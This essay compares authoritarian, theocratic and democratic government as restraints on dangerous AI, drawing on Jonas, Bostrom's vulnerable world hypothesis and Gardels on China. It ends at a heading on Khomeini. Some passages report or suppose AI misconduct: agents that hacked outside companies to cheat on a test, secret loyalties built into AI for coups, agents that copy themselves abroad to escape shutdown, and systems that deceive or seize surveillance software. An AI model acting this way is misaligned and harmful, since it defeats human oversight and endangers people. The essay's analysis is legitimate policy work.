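# Authoritarian, Theocratic and Democratic Government as Safeguards Against Dangerous AI

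## The question and the terms it turns on

Political theorists, AI researchers and commentators disagree about what kind of government could best restrain artificial intelligence that might kill or disempower most people. Most of the leading AI companies work in the United States, a democracy, and some writers consider democracies too slow, too short-sighted or too close to industry to stop these companies. A few of them also ask whether a government without elections, or one bound by religious law, would do better. Their opponents answer that such governments make worse mistakes, that they have no right to rule, or that living under one permanently would itself be a catastrophe.

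The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. As Smith (2026) recounts in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed. Their agreement was not binding, and some observers, including Gardels (2026) in *Why China Will Rule AI*, concluded that open societies have no authority able to control the technology.

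Others saw the call for such an authority as the greater danger. The investor Peter Thiel told closed-door audiences in Nashville that AI regulation leads towards centralised control and a "one world government", according to Tuddenham's *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (2026). Matthew Petti argued more modestly in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that leave AI less transparent and more consolidated. Lind argued in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) that existing law, with some modifications, is enough, because AI is a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce or defence and needs no regime of its own. If Lind is right, most of the dispute is settled. But existing law mostly punishes harm after it happens, and the disaster at issue might leave nobody alive to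 bring a case.

### Three questions

The debate involves three questions: whether a non-democratic government would restrain AI more effectively than a democratic one, whether that effectiveness would give it the right to rule, and whether democracies can restrain AI themselves. Writers on every side move between these questions without distinguishing them, though each requires a different kind of evidence.

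Whether one form of government restrains AI more effectively than another is a factual question, but answering it requires defining "restrain". Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes three abilities that safe development requires: building new capabilities safely, tracking and forecasting their risks, and "capability restraint", which means steering or holding back development when safety demands it. A government could have a great deal of capability restraint but very little ability to forecast risks, so it could stop any project without knowing which ones to stop.

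A government's power to act fast also does not determine whether it will halt AI or deploy it. Enow observes in *The 30-Day problem* that authoritarian regimes can order the use of AI across government without parliamentary debate, public consultation or judicial review. Enow worries that democracies will therefore fall behind in deployment. A regime that could halt AI quickly because it can skip these steps can use the same power to roll it out.

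Whether a government has the right to rule is a moral question, and a record of successfully restraining dangerous AI could not settle it alone. A kidnapper who keeps a hostage safe from a flood still has no right to the hostage's obedience afterwards.

Whether democracies can cope with dangerous AI depends partly on institutions that do not yet exist. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, thinks they can if legislatures write specific duties and firm deadlines into law instead of leaving vague mandates to slow agencies. If Kornbluh is wrong, it does not follow that an autocracy could do better. Both might fail, a possibility that arguments for concentrated power often leave out.

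### Regime types and the right to rule

In a democracy, citizens have basic political rights and can remove their government through free elections. An authoritarian government concentrates executive power in rulers whom citizens cannot remove through free elections and who can restrict rights at will. A theocracy is government by clergy, or under a law that religious authorities consider divine and interpret for everyone else.

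Denmark, China and Iran will serve as examples. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual survey of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, gives Denmark the world's highest score for liberal democracy. It ranks China near the bottom and classes it as a closed autocracy. In Iran, a cleric holds the highest office, that of supreme leader.

Real states mix these features. Iran has a supreme leader but also an elected president and parliament, though a council of clerics and jurists vets the candidates. Nord and colleagues classify it as an electoral autocracy, like Egypt and Türkiye. Soldiers now hold much of the power. A US-Israeli strike on 28 February 2026 killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son and successor Mojtaba has not appeared in public since. Azizi's *Tehran Games* (2026) describes Mojtaba as consolidating power through deputies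 such as Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards who now runs the national security council. By contrast, Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* (2026) reported that six men from a council of generals and bureaucrats dominated decisions. On either account, it would be a mistake to infer Iranian policy directly from Islamic jurisprudence.

The United States is a different kind of mixed case. V-Dem distinguishes electoral democracy, which requires free and recurring elections and a reasonably level playing field, from liberal democracy, which also requires effective checks on the executive by courts and legislature and a strong rule of law. Nord and colleagues find that in 2025 the United States lost its standing as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. Their measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third,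 but elections stayed largely sound, so the country remains a democracy in the sense used here. People who blame "democracy" for slowness usually mean the checks, which a country can lose while keeping its elections.

The survey counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, but 21 countries are so close to the dividing line between the two that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side.

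*Political Legitimacy* (2010), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the subject, opens by distinguishing two senses of "legitimacy". In the descriptive sense, a government is legitimate if its subjects accept it. In the normative sense, it is legitimate if it has a moral right to rule, which includes a right to issue commands and perhaps to enforce them. This report always uses the normative sense. Acceptance can come from fear, habit, propaganda or prosperity, and a government that shut down a dangerous AI project might well earn real gratitude, but none of these gives it a right to rule. An argument from "it kept us safe" to "it may rule us" needs a further premise about how much safety counts. The political theorist Ross Mittiga supplies one by treating protection as the foundational part of legitimacy and acceptable use of power as a contingent part.

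### Which dangers

People who call AI dangerous can have very different dangers in mind, and a government that is good at preventing one may be useless against another or make it worse.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) describes "rogue AIs", powerful systems that would carry out harmful goals whether or not any human intended the result. Many AI researchers take this risk seriously. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that Smith cites, the median researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. These figures reflect expert worry rather than a measured frequency, but they are hard to dismiss.

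Gyges (2026) argues in *AI Isn't That Dangerous* that people can unplug today's AI because it depends on them around the clock for electricity, hardware and maintenance. Gyges blames poor supervision for incidents such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that episode, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked into outside companies in an attempt to cheat on a test. The argument is fair for present systems in well-monitored buildings, but it is much weaker against the slower danger that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. On their account, companies, ministries and armies replace people with more competitive machines one role at a time, until votes and consumer choices no longer have any influence. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and at no point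 do the people able to shut the systems down have a reason to do so.

Sudden and gradual loss of control call for different remedies. To prevent a sudden loss, a state has to stop a small number of developers from building or running a system that nobody knows how to control, perhaps through a moratorium (an agreed or legally imposed halt). The halt has to hold everywhere, since one developer is enough to cause the loss. A gradual loss involves no single project to halt, so governments would have to keep people in charge of economic and political life for decades, against the commercial interest of almost everyone involved.

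Misuse for weapons is a danger that comes from users. Kornbluh cites a US Government Accountability Office test in which investigators posing as attackers got four leading chatbots to produce workable plans for a bombing and for an attack on the power grid, each in under 12 hours. Millions of people could attempt such misuse. Restraining them means safeguards inside the models, checks on who buys access, and, at the extreme, what theorists call preventive policing, the ability of a state to stop almost anyone from carrying out a forbidden act. Surveillance states have an obvious claim to be good at preventive policing.

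Another danger is that people who control AI could use it to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how advanced AI could remove that obstacle. Leaders could replace human personnel with AI systems loyal only to them, or the head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into its systems. A very small group, even one person, might then take over an established democracy.

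In this case, the restraint has to bind the government itself. Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Torges says the figure rests largely on gut estimates. The breakdown is more useful than the total, because it shows that most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only a company leader come to about 8 per cent, because a company has to get past a state that can stop it. So the authority best placed to stop a reckless developer or a terrorist is also the most likely to abuse AI itself. Much of the disagreement about regime types is over how to weigh that protection against that risk.

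### What AI can do now and who builds it

The systems in question already exist. Smith notes that by September 2026 AI had settled a famous mathematical question that human experts had failed to answer for nearly a hundred years. AI agents can also break into company networks. A security firm says its agents entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours, though Kornbluh cites the episode as evidence of the AI companies' lax security. AI is speeding up its own development too. Kornbluh reports that the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI is doing more of the work. Amodei gave the next step, AI that improves itself without human help, as one of the reasons for slowing down.

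A handful of American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. Chinese companies compete with them, in part by copying American models through tens of thousands of fake accounts. No theocracy builds frontier AI, so the case for religious authority concerns influence over technology that others build. The American and Chinese governments have the most power over the race. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, point out that each fears giving the other an advantage by slowing down first. They think that verification and a witness all sides find credible could ease that fear without placing AI under a single world power.

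### Where a state can take hold

Software is easy to copy and hard to police, but frontier AI also depends on things that a state can find and control.

Chips are the most tangible of these. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of these specialised processors, which are part of what the field calls compute. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. A government can count chips, tax them, license their sale or block their export. Smugglers get round such rules, and a chip-smuggling scandal was unfolding in the United States in November 2026.

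The chips sit in data centres, which are large, fixed and use a lot of power. Inspectors can visit them and a grid operator can cut off their electricity, so Gyges's remark about the plug is partly right. But a state's legal authority ends at its border, and beyond that it has only diplomacy and force. Azizi reports that Rezaei has named the data centres under construction in the Gulf states as legitimate targets if the war with the United States resumes.

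Companies are few and easy to locate, so a legislature can put duties on them directly. Kornbluh's list of proposals includes one by two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, to make the biggest developers maintain a means of shutting down their most capable models. The difficulty is that the government has few resources compared with the companies. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of about $10 million a year, by Kornbluh's figures, and Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

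The companies rely on a fairly small pool of specialists, whom a state can license, recruit, forbid to work or imprison. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting in September 2026 would provide 20-year sentences for people who work on superintelligence. Staff can also try to influence the state. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have called on the US government to back an international slowdown. Control over staff will matter less as AI does more of the research.

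Finally, a government can control the release of models by requiring tests before anyone outside the developer may use them. This helps most against misuse. The tests come too late if developers lose control of a system while building it, or if a company's leaders privately use it for their own ends, which is why a bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would also require testing before broad internal use. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies.

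### Five positions

Five answers to the dispute have serious defenders or deserve a serious defence.

- Only a government that elections, courts and lobbyists cannot block will stop a dangerous technology in time.
- Religious authority can set limits on technology that neither the market nor a passing majority may bargain away.
- Democracies make fewer fatal mistakes, because a free press, an opposition and independent courts bring errors to light while there is still time to correct them.
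- An autocracy armed with AI might never fall, and permanent tyranny is a catastrophe of the same order as the ones it promises to prevent.
- A democracy can borrow the speed of concentrated power through emergency powers, legal powers to act outside normal procedures for the length of a crisis, and then give them back.

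## The case for concentrated power

The most serious argument for a government without elections starts from the fact that future generations cannot vote. Someone born in 2100 has as much at stake in today's decisions about dangerous technology as anyone now alive, but elected governments answer only to the living. The philosopher Hans Jonas made this problem central to *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. Critics have faulted him ever since for a passage about tyranny in the book.

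### Jonas on the duty to future people

Jonas knew the dangers of dictatorship firsthand. He was a German Jew who emigrated after the Nazis came to power, fought them in the British army and lost his mother at Auschwitz. He wrote about ecological damage and biotechnology rather than AI, but his reasoning applies to any technology whose effects spread further than its makers can foresee.

*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973), an essay that led to the book, started from a gap in older moral theories. Kant asked people to act only on rules that everyone could follow without contradiction, but Jonas pointed out that a generation could, without contradicting itself, secure its own happiness in ways that lead to humanity's extinction. He proposed a further command: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He addressed it to public policy because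 private conduct rarely has effects on that scale.

The command is difficult to obey when forecasts are unreliable. Jonas's solution was a "heuristics of fear", a method of finding out what matters by imagining its loss. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) reconstructs the method in two steps. People first use the best available science to picture what a technology might destroy. They then learn what they value from their recoil, often more clearly than from their hopes. Jonas concluded that decision-makers must never gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity, and that they must give a bad forecast priority over a good one as long as the bad one is possible, even if it is not certain.

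Jonas thought that the prospect of nuclear war frightens people without any effort on their part, which helps them behave sensibly. Slow harm to strangers two centuries away frightens almost nobody, so he argued that people have a duty to learn to be moved by it.

Jonas's rule is awkward to apply because one can imagine AI ending humanity if governments hold back, and an endless police state if they act. The rule protects the essence of humanity as well as its existence, so it counts against both courses.

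Jonas's criticism of democracy follows from the same concern. Public agencies respond to interests that can make themselves felt, and those of future people cannot. "The non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless," he wrote in the 1973 essay. By the time they can complain, the culprits will be dead. Jonas asked what force could represent the future in the present, but he thought it was necessary to ask first what insight should guide that force. He admitted he was stuck on this question because modern science had undermined confidence in any objective standard of value. This admission considerably weakens the case for a strong ruler, since a government could have the force to protect the future without reliable knowledge of what to protect.

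### What Jonas said about tyranny

In the book, Jonas compared forms of government by their ability to make people consume less. He assumed an emergency in which present trends lead to universal catastrophe, and he doubted that comfortable voters would give up much for their descendants or for poorer nations. He thought a Marxist state without its utopian promises had an advantage, because Marxism could inspire enthusiasm for sacrifice. He suggested that such an emergency might require a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny". He also considered mass deception, like the "noble lie" that Plato allowed rulers to tell for the common good.

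Jonas endorsed some of these ideas and only considered others. He endorsed the duty to future people, the priority of bad forecasts, and a state with the authority to limit technology and consumption. He also accepted some compulsion, writing that the solution lay in this direction, "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". He only considered tyranny and the noble lie as last resorts in an emergency. The better hope, he said, was that the grim truth might inspire people without any lie.

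Jonas answered his critics when he accepted the Friedenspreis des Deutschen Buchhandels (1987), the peace prize of the German book trade. He complained that people had read his remark about the "spectre of tyranny" as a recommendation, when he had meant it as a warning. Extreme situations leave no room for the cumbersome procedures of democracy, he argued, so democracies must not let such situations arise.

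He also passed on a suggestion from constitutional experts about how they might avoid it. A constitution could require special legislation for new technologies with possibly irreversible effects, rather than leaving them to the market, with long moratoria and qualified majorities (more votes than a simple majority). In that field the law would forbid whatever it did not expressly permit. Jonas conceded that this would do nothing about damage already under way, which people could stem only by changing how they consume. That would mean losing some market freedom, but he thought political freedom could survive the loss. He also placed some hope in smaller disasters, because Chernobyl had persuaded more people than preaching had.

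Dinneen goes further and reads the passage on tyranny as an exercise in the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten citizens into restraining themselves while they still have the choice. This reading fits the speech, but it fits less well with the phrase "compelled if necessary" or with Jonas's remark that political science might need a new Machiavelli who would teach in secret. Another critic, Kerry Whiteside, accused Jonas of comparing real democracies with an idealised communism. Dinneen replies that Jonas discussed actual communist states and their difficulties, but also asks whether history contains a single well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny.

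The American economist Robert Heilbroner, in *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), doubted that democracies could manage the cuts in consumption he thought unavoidable, and expected authoritarian governments to take over the task. The American political scientist William Ophuls, in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977), compared a society short of resources to a ship in dangerous waters, where passengers have good reason to put the few who can navigate in command. The comparison holds only if people can identify capable rulers and trust them to pursue the right goals.

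### Bostrom's vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by Nick Bostrom, considers the danger of a single discovery rather than the slow exhaustion that mainly worried Jonas, Heilbroner and Ophuls. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot uninvent a technology.

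Nuclear weapons show what he means by luck. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, and that the physicist Leo Szilard had realised this in 1933. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government that wanted to ban nuclear physics would have had the same problem.

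This is a strong example of a danger that open government cannot handle. A democracy has to justify a ban in public, and explaining this one would reveal how to make the weapon. But Bostrom then supposes that President Roosevelt has all the political support he needs and a Supreme Court willing to approve the ban. The secret still gets out through curious students, disgruntled employees and scientists in other countries, so even a government with no domestic opposition would have failed to contain it.

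The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll would be more than double that of both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. He set the threshold short of extinction, at a level of harm he thought could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies.

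The default condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. States have no dependable way to solve shared problems when their vital security interests conflict.
- People's motives vary widely. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

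Under these conditions a technology could bring about devastation by several routes.

| Vulnerability | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have strong incentives to cause destruction, or to risk it | An arms race in which whoever strikes first survives |
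| Type-2b | Very many actors gain from small harms that add up | Global warming several times more severe than the real one |
| Type-0 | Well-meaning people misjudge a hidden risk | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter |

AI could fit more than one row. Chatbots that help people build weapons would belong with the easy bombs. The gradual replacement of people by machines resembles the climate case, since each employer gains from a step that does little harm by itself. Bostrom himself classes a race to superintelligence with the nuclear first strike. In that race, the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless.

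### Policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world, one of which is to restrict technology. Giving up invention altogether would mean permanent stagnation, which he counts as an existential catastrophe, but he favours holding back some particularly dangerous lines of research.

Another approach is to change what people want. This would do little against lone destroyers, because nobody knows how many of them it would take for a black ball to cause a catastrophe. Suppose the number could lie anywhere in a range of several powers of ten, each equally likely. Halving the number of would-be destroyers moves it down that range by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which is a tenth of the range if it spans three powers of ten and a twentieth if it spans six. Bostrom therefore thinks that halving their number might reduce the risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

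Bostrom therefore puts most weight on extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Preventive policing defends against an individual who would cause mass destruction. It does little about states that race each other, and he suspects it could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars depended on governments that were good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Restraining rival states requires an institution that can bind all of them. If the main danger from AI is a race between developers in rival countries, a more powerful police force in one of those countries will not end it.

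To show how far preventive policing might have to go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload encrypted video and sound. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask for an explanation or send a police unit or a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both people and software monitor the officers. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person per year, the scheme could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output. The savings from reducing ordinary crime might pay for it.

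Bostrom also gives a reason to build a surveillance system early. A black ball might give only hours or days of warning, for example if a blogger explained how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. That is too little time to build a reliable system, but a state could build one in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom admits that this creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism" and suggests reducing it by requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system operates. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in a panic.

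Bostrom's proposals do not require dictatorship. Preventive policing as he defines it suppresses only acts that a very large supermajority opposes, and an elected government could in principle do that under laws its citizens had approved. Global governance would not require any state to give up elections either. But his argument also leaves room for worse arrangements. He writes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He also compares a state that refused the necessary surveillance on privacy grounds to a failed state that shelters terrorists.

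Bostrom's conclusions are more cautious than his scenarios. He treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but maintains that nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He claims only a "pro tanto" reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. Those considerations include the risks that despots will use surveillance to prevent rebellion, and that a world government will fall into the wrong hands and never allow an alternative. Bostrom leaves the weighing to others, so anyone who cites him in support of authoritarian rule still has to show that the benefits outweigh these risks.

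### Gardels on China

Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema, thinks authoritarian rule has the advantage, though he does not ask for it either. He argues that authority in the West has become fragmented. Scientists, popes and monarchs warn about AI to no effect. Legislators are slow and appear not to understand it. When technology executives ask for regulation, people suspect them of trying to form a cartel. The American president has dismissed the worry as a hoax. With so many conflicting voices and interests, Gardels hopes at most that the companies will slow down voluntarily.

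The Chinese Communist Party faces no such deadlock. Power in China, he writes, is "hard for others to get, easily used and nearly impossible ever to lose". There, aligning AI with human values means aligning it with the Party. He expects the Party to thwart any superintelligent machine that threatens its dominance.

Gardels cites as evidence a September 2026 article by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin. Chen warned that hostile forces use deepfakes and automated trolls to spread political rumours, and that new American models make cyberattacks much cheaper and easier. He also listed espionage and military competition as dangers. The article shows that the government takes AI seriously as a matter of power, but these dangers come mostly from people who use AI against the Party and the state. Gardels himself notes that official Chinese propaganda calls Western warnings about loss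 of control "fear-mongering".

The best part of Gardels's argument is that the Party has a motive to stop a machine that might overthrow it. But Party leaders would have to recognise such a machine in time, and a system that obeyed them, strengthened their police and caught their enemies would look like an asset until very late. The rules China enforces on its own developers are a better guide to its restraint than a minister's list of enemies.

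### Why concentrated power might work

Critics say democracies are slow, short-sighted and open to lobbying. They argue that rulers who need nobody's consent would act faster, look further ahead, ignore industry's money and force companies to obey.

Speed is the easiest of these advantages to grant. A ruler who needs no vote can order a shutdown the same afternoon, while American proposals to require shutdown mechanisms and earlier testing have yet to become law. In a sudden crisis, that difference could be decisive. But Bostrom's point about short warning times complicates this advantage, because an instant decision is useless unless inspectors, monitoring equipment and legal duties are already in place. A democracy can build all of these at its ordinary pace if it begins early enough. And, as Enow observed, a ruler who can shut AI down quickly can also deploy it quickly.

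The claim that autocrats plan further ahead is weaker. A leader who expects to govern for thirty years can accept costs that a politician facing an election in two years would avoid. Freedom from voters allows a ruler to care about the distant future, but nothing makes the ruler do so. Autocrats also have urgent worries, such as rivals, coups, succession and the need to keep soldiers and officials content. Future generations cannot put pressure on an autocrat either, since they can neither lobby nor revolt.

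Lobbying is a problem for democracies, particularly when AI companies are vastly richer than the agencies that test their products. The companies can fund campaigns, hire former officials and warn that strict rules will send jobs abroad. An autocrat can ignore this pressure. But ministries, armies and state companies also compete for a ruler's favour, out of public view. If the security services want a powerful AI system for themselves, the government can build it without any lobbying from companies.

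The most persuasive part of the case is the power to coerce companies. Only a handful of firms can build frontier AI, and a government that can detain their executives and seize their data centres without a court's approval could stop them very quickly. Democracies can also use force against companies. Senator Sanders's draft bill proposes long prison sentences for work on superintelligence, but an accused researcher would get a trial. Legislators would also have to pass the bill first, which may be the greater obstacle.

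How a government uses its power over a technology depends on what it wants. After Szilard and Einstein warned Roosevelt about nuclear fission, the American government eventually took firm control of the field and used it to build a bomb as fast as possible, partly for fear that Germany would have one first. Many of the scientists later favoured international control of atomic energy, but by then, as Bostrom recounts, they had no control over policy. A government that believes its rivals are close to superintelligence would be tempted to do the same, whether or not it is democratic.

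### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson questioned a belief that many people in the technology world hold, that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, computers and the like. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post that borrows Bostrom's title, Hanson (2018) replied that nobody had shown a data series with such a trend. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The index rose steeply until the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons and Kalashnikov rifles were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heaviest weapons required large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

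This is a good reply to the claim that individuals are steadily becoming deadlier, but a weaker one to Bostrom, whose argument requires only one black ball. A flat trend up to 2018 is little evidence about a technology that people had not yet invented, and AI may replace the large support team.

Hanson's other, stronger objection is that extreme scenarios may make bad policy, just as lawyers say bad cases make bad law. For every unlikely disaster that would justify more government, someone can construct another that would justify less, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. Bostrom says almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger government because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that anyone looking for new benefits should also look for new drawbacks. Cheap, constant surveillance is a new technology, so the old literature on tyranny may understate what it can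 do.

A defender of Enlightenment values, such as free inquiry, open criticism and limits on government, can add that a state that watches all its citizens will still run its own laboratories and weapons programmes, which could produce dangerous technologies. In 1954 American scientists set off a hydrogen bomb in a secret test called Castle Bravo. They expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. Fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom uses the test to show how easily experts can overlook a hidden risk. The scientists also made this mistake in a closed government programme, where few outsiders could check the calculations.

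Openness can be dangerous, as the imaginary bomb made of glass and metal shows. Liberal states do keep some secrets, with mixed success. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published details of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The writer argued that secrecy let the nuclear establishment avoid scrutiny. Both sides had a point. A free society probably has to accept narrow exceptions to free publication, but these are far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera.

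### Steering before discovery

Scientists usually have some idea of where their work is heading, and funders and regulators can influence which work gets done. Research is therefore less of a blind draw than the image of the urn suggests. If nobody could know the colour of a ball until it was out, catching whoever misused it would be the only general defence left. But if scientists, funders and regulators can see dangerous inventions coming and either avoid them or prepare for them, much of the case for universal surveillance disappears.

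Bostrom accepts a good deal of this. He suggests imagining that the balls have textures that hint at their colour, and that elastic bands tie some together, so that one discovery brings others with it. He also proposes "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that protections arrive before the weapons they guard against. This helps even if every possible technology is eventually developed. For example, governments could discourage research into enriching uranium with lasers, since cheaper enrichment would make bombs easier to build. A few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, so that laboratories didn't need their own machines.

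AI suits this approach better than the bomb in Szilard's imaginary notebook would have. Researchers have discussed the dangers of superintelligence for years without having built it, and training the largest models requires chips and data centres that a government can find. Steering AI requires powers over funding, licences and the sale of equipment, which democracies already exercise in other fields. Jonas's constitutional proposal also fits this approach, since its moratorium and qualified majority would apply before a technology reached the market.

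Steering has limits, as Bostrom also points out. It may only buy time, and it offers no lasting protection from a weapon that no defence can stop. States also compete, so a country that holds back a dangerous line of research may see a rival pursue it, and concentrating power at home does not solve that problem.

### Threats and AI agents

An authoritarian government's power over AI companies comes from its ability to punish people. Executives and engineers fear prison, ruin and harm to their families, but an AI agent has no body to lock up, no relatives and no career. If it has goals that shutdown would frustrate, a threat to shut it down could influence its behaviour. However, an agent that had copied itself onto machines in other countries would have little reason to believe the threat. After agents hacked into outside companies in July 2026, prosecutors could pursue only the people and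 firms responsible for them, because no criminal penalty could be applied to the agents themselves.

A defender of concentrated power can reply that controlling people is enough to control AI. People have to design, fund and power a dangerous system before it can exist, and a government they fear enough can stop them all. If a system escapes, the same government can cut off power to a city without a judge's approval. This argument is sound but limited, because an authoritarian state's advantage is greatest before anyone has lost control, when a democracy also has time to act through law. The advantage shrinks once an AI system can copy itself abroad or pay people to help it, and shrinks further as machines take over the jobs of people the state can frighten.

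Bostrom designed his version of preventive policing for people whom no punishment can deter, and it works by catching them in the act. An AI agent that cannot be deterred resembles a member of the apocalyptic residual in that respect. But the freedom tag records hands, voices, keyboards and screens, and an agent running in a data centre uses none of them. The authorities would have to monitor the computing itself, at a speed and volume that no staff of human officers could follow, so they would need other AI systems to do it.

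The Panopticon already depends on AI to decide which recordings a human officer sees. If a hostile system deceived that software, the officers would have no reason to look. If it took over the software, it would control a surveillance network that reached almost everyone on Earth.

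## The case for religious authority over technology

Jonas was unsure what insight should guide a powerful state, and this led him towards religion. In his 1973 essay he wondered whether people could restrain their new powers without restoring the category of the sacred, which he thought science had destroyed more thoroughly than any other. He did not propose a return to faith, because a religion that people have lost cannot serve as an ethics. A defender of religious authority can answer that most people have not lost theirs. Christians and Muslims alone make up more than half of the world's population. A government bound by divine law would also claim to have a settled view of what it must protect, which Jonas's well-informed tyrant lacked.

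### Why a sacred prohibition might hold

Suppose a regulator permits an AI project whenever its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. A company that promises to cure cancer needs only to persuade the regulator that the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred. The company pays for most of the studies, and if it fails, it can try again with a bigger promise. If the rule instead forbids building a mind to rival the human one, whatever its benefits, a more favorable estimate is not enough to win approval, though officials could still break the rule or redefine its terms.

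Some psychological evidence supports the idea that sacred commitments are hard to buy off. In experiments published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues offered Israeli settlers and Palestinians hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something many of them held sacred. Among those who did, adding money to a deal increased anger and support for violence. But people can hold a dangerous technology sacred as easily as a ban on one. A related study that Morteza Dehghani, Atran and others published in 2010 found that a minority of Iranians held their country's nuclear programme sacred, and that offering them economic rewards for abandoning it had the same effect.

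Believers also enforce religious rules on themselves. Hundreds of millions of Muslims fast during Ramadan even at home, where no police watch them. If the few thousand specialists who can build frontier AI thought it a grave sin to build superintelligence, a state would need far less surveillance than Bostrom's freedom tags would involve. This makes the argument attractive, but it depends on nearly all of those specialists sharing the belief, and faith can also lead scientists to take part in destruction. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists among its members when it released sarin nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

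The remaining argument is that divine law constrains the ruler, who cannot change it by decree as a dictator can change ordinary law. The legal scholar Noah Feldman argued in *The Fall and Rise of the Islamic State* (2008) that this worked in the classical Islamic world, where scholars interpreted the law and could limit what the caliph did because he needed their support to appear legitimate. This history supports a clergy that is separate from the government. Once clerics take over the government, nobody outside it has the authority to hold them to the law.

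Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) has the best-known fictional version of a sacred ban. Thousands of years before the story, humanity destroyed its computers in a holy war, the Butlerian Jihad, and adopted the commandment "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." The ban has lasted because every major power accepts it and trains people to do the work of computers. Herbert's characters live under it in a feudal empire of dynasties, slavery and religious manipulation, and by the end of the book a messianic ruler is about to unleash another holy war.

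### Khomeini's guardianship of the jurist

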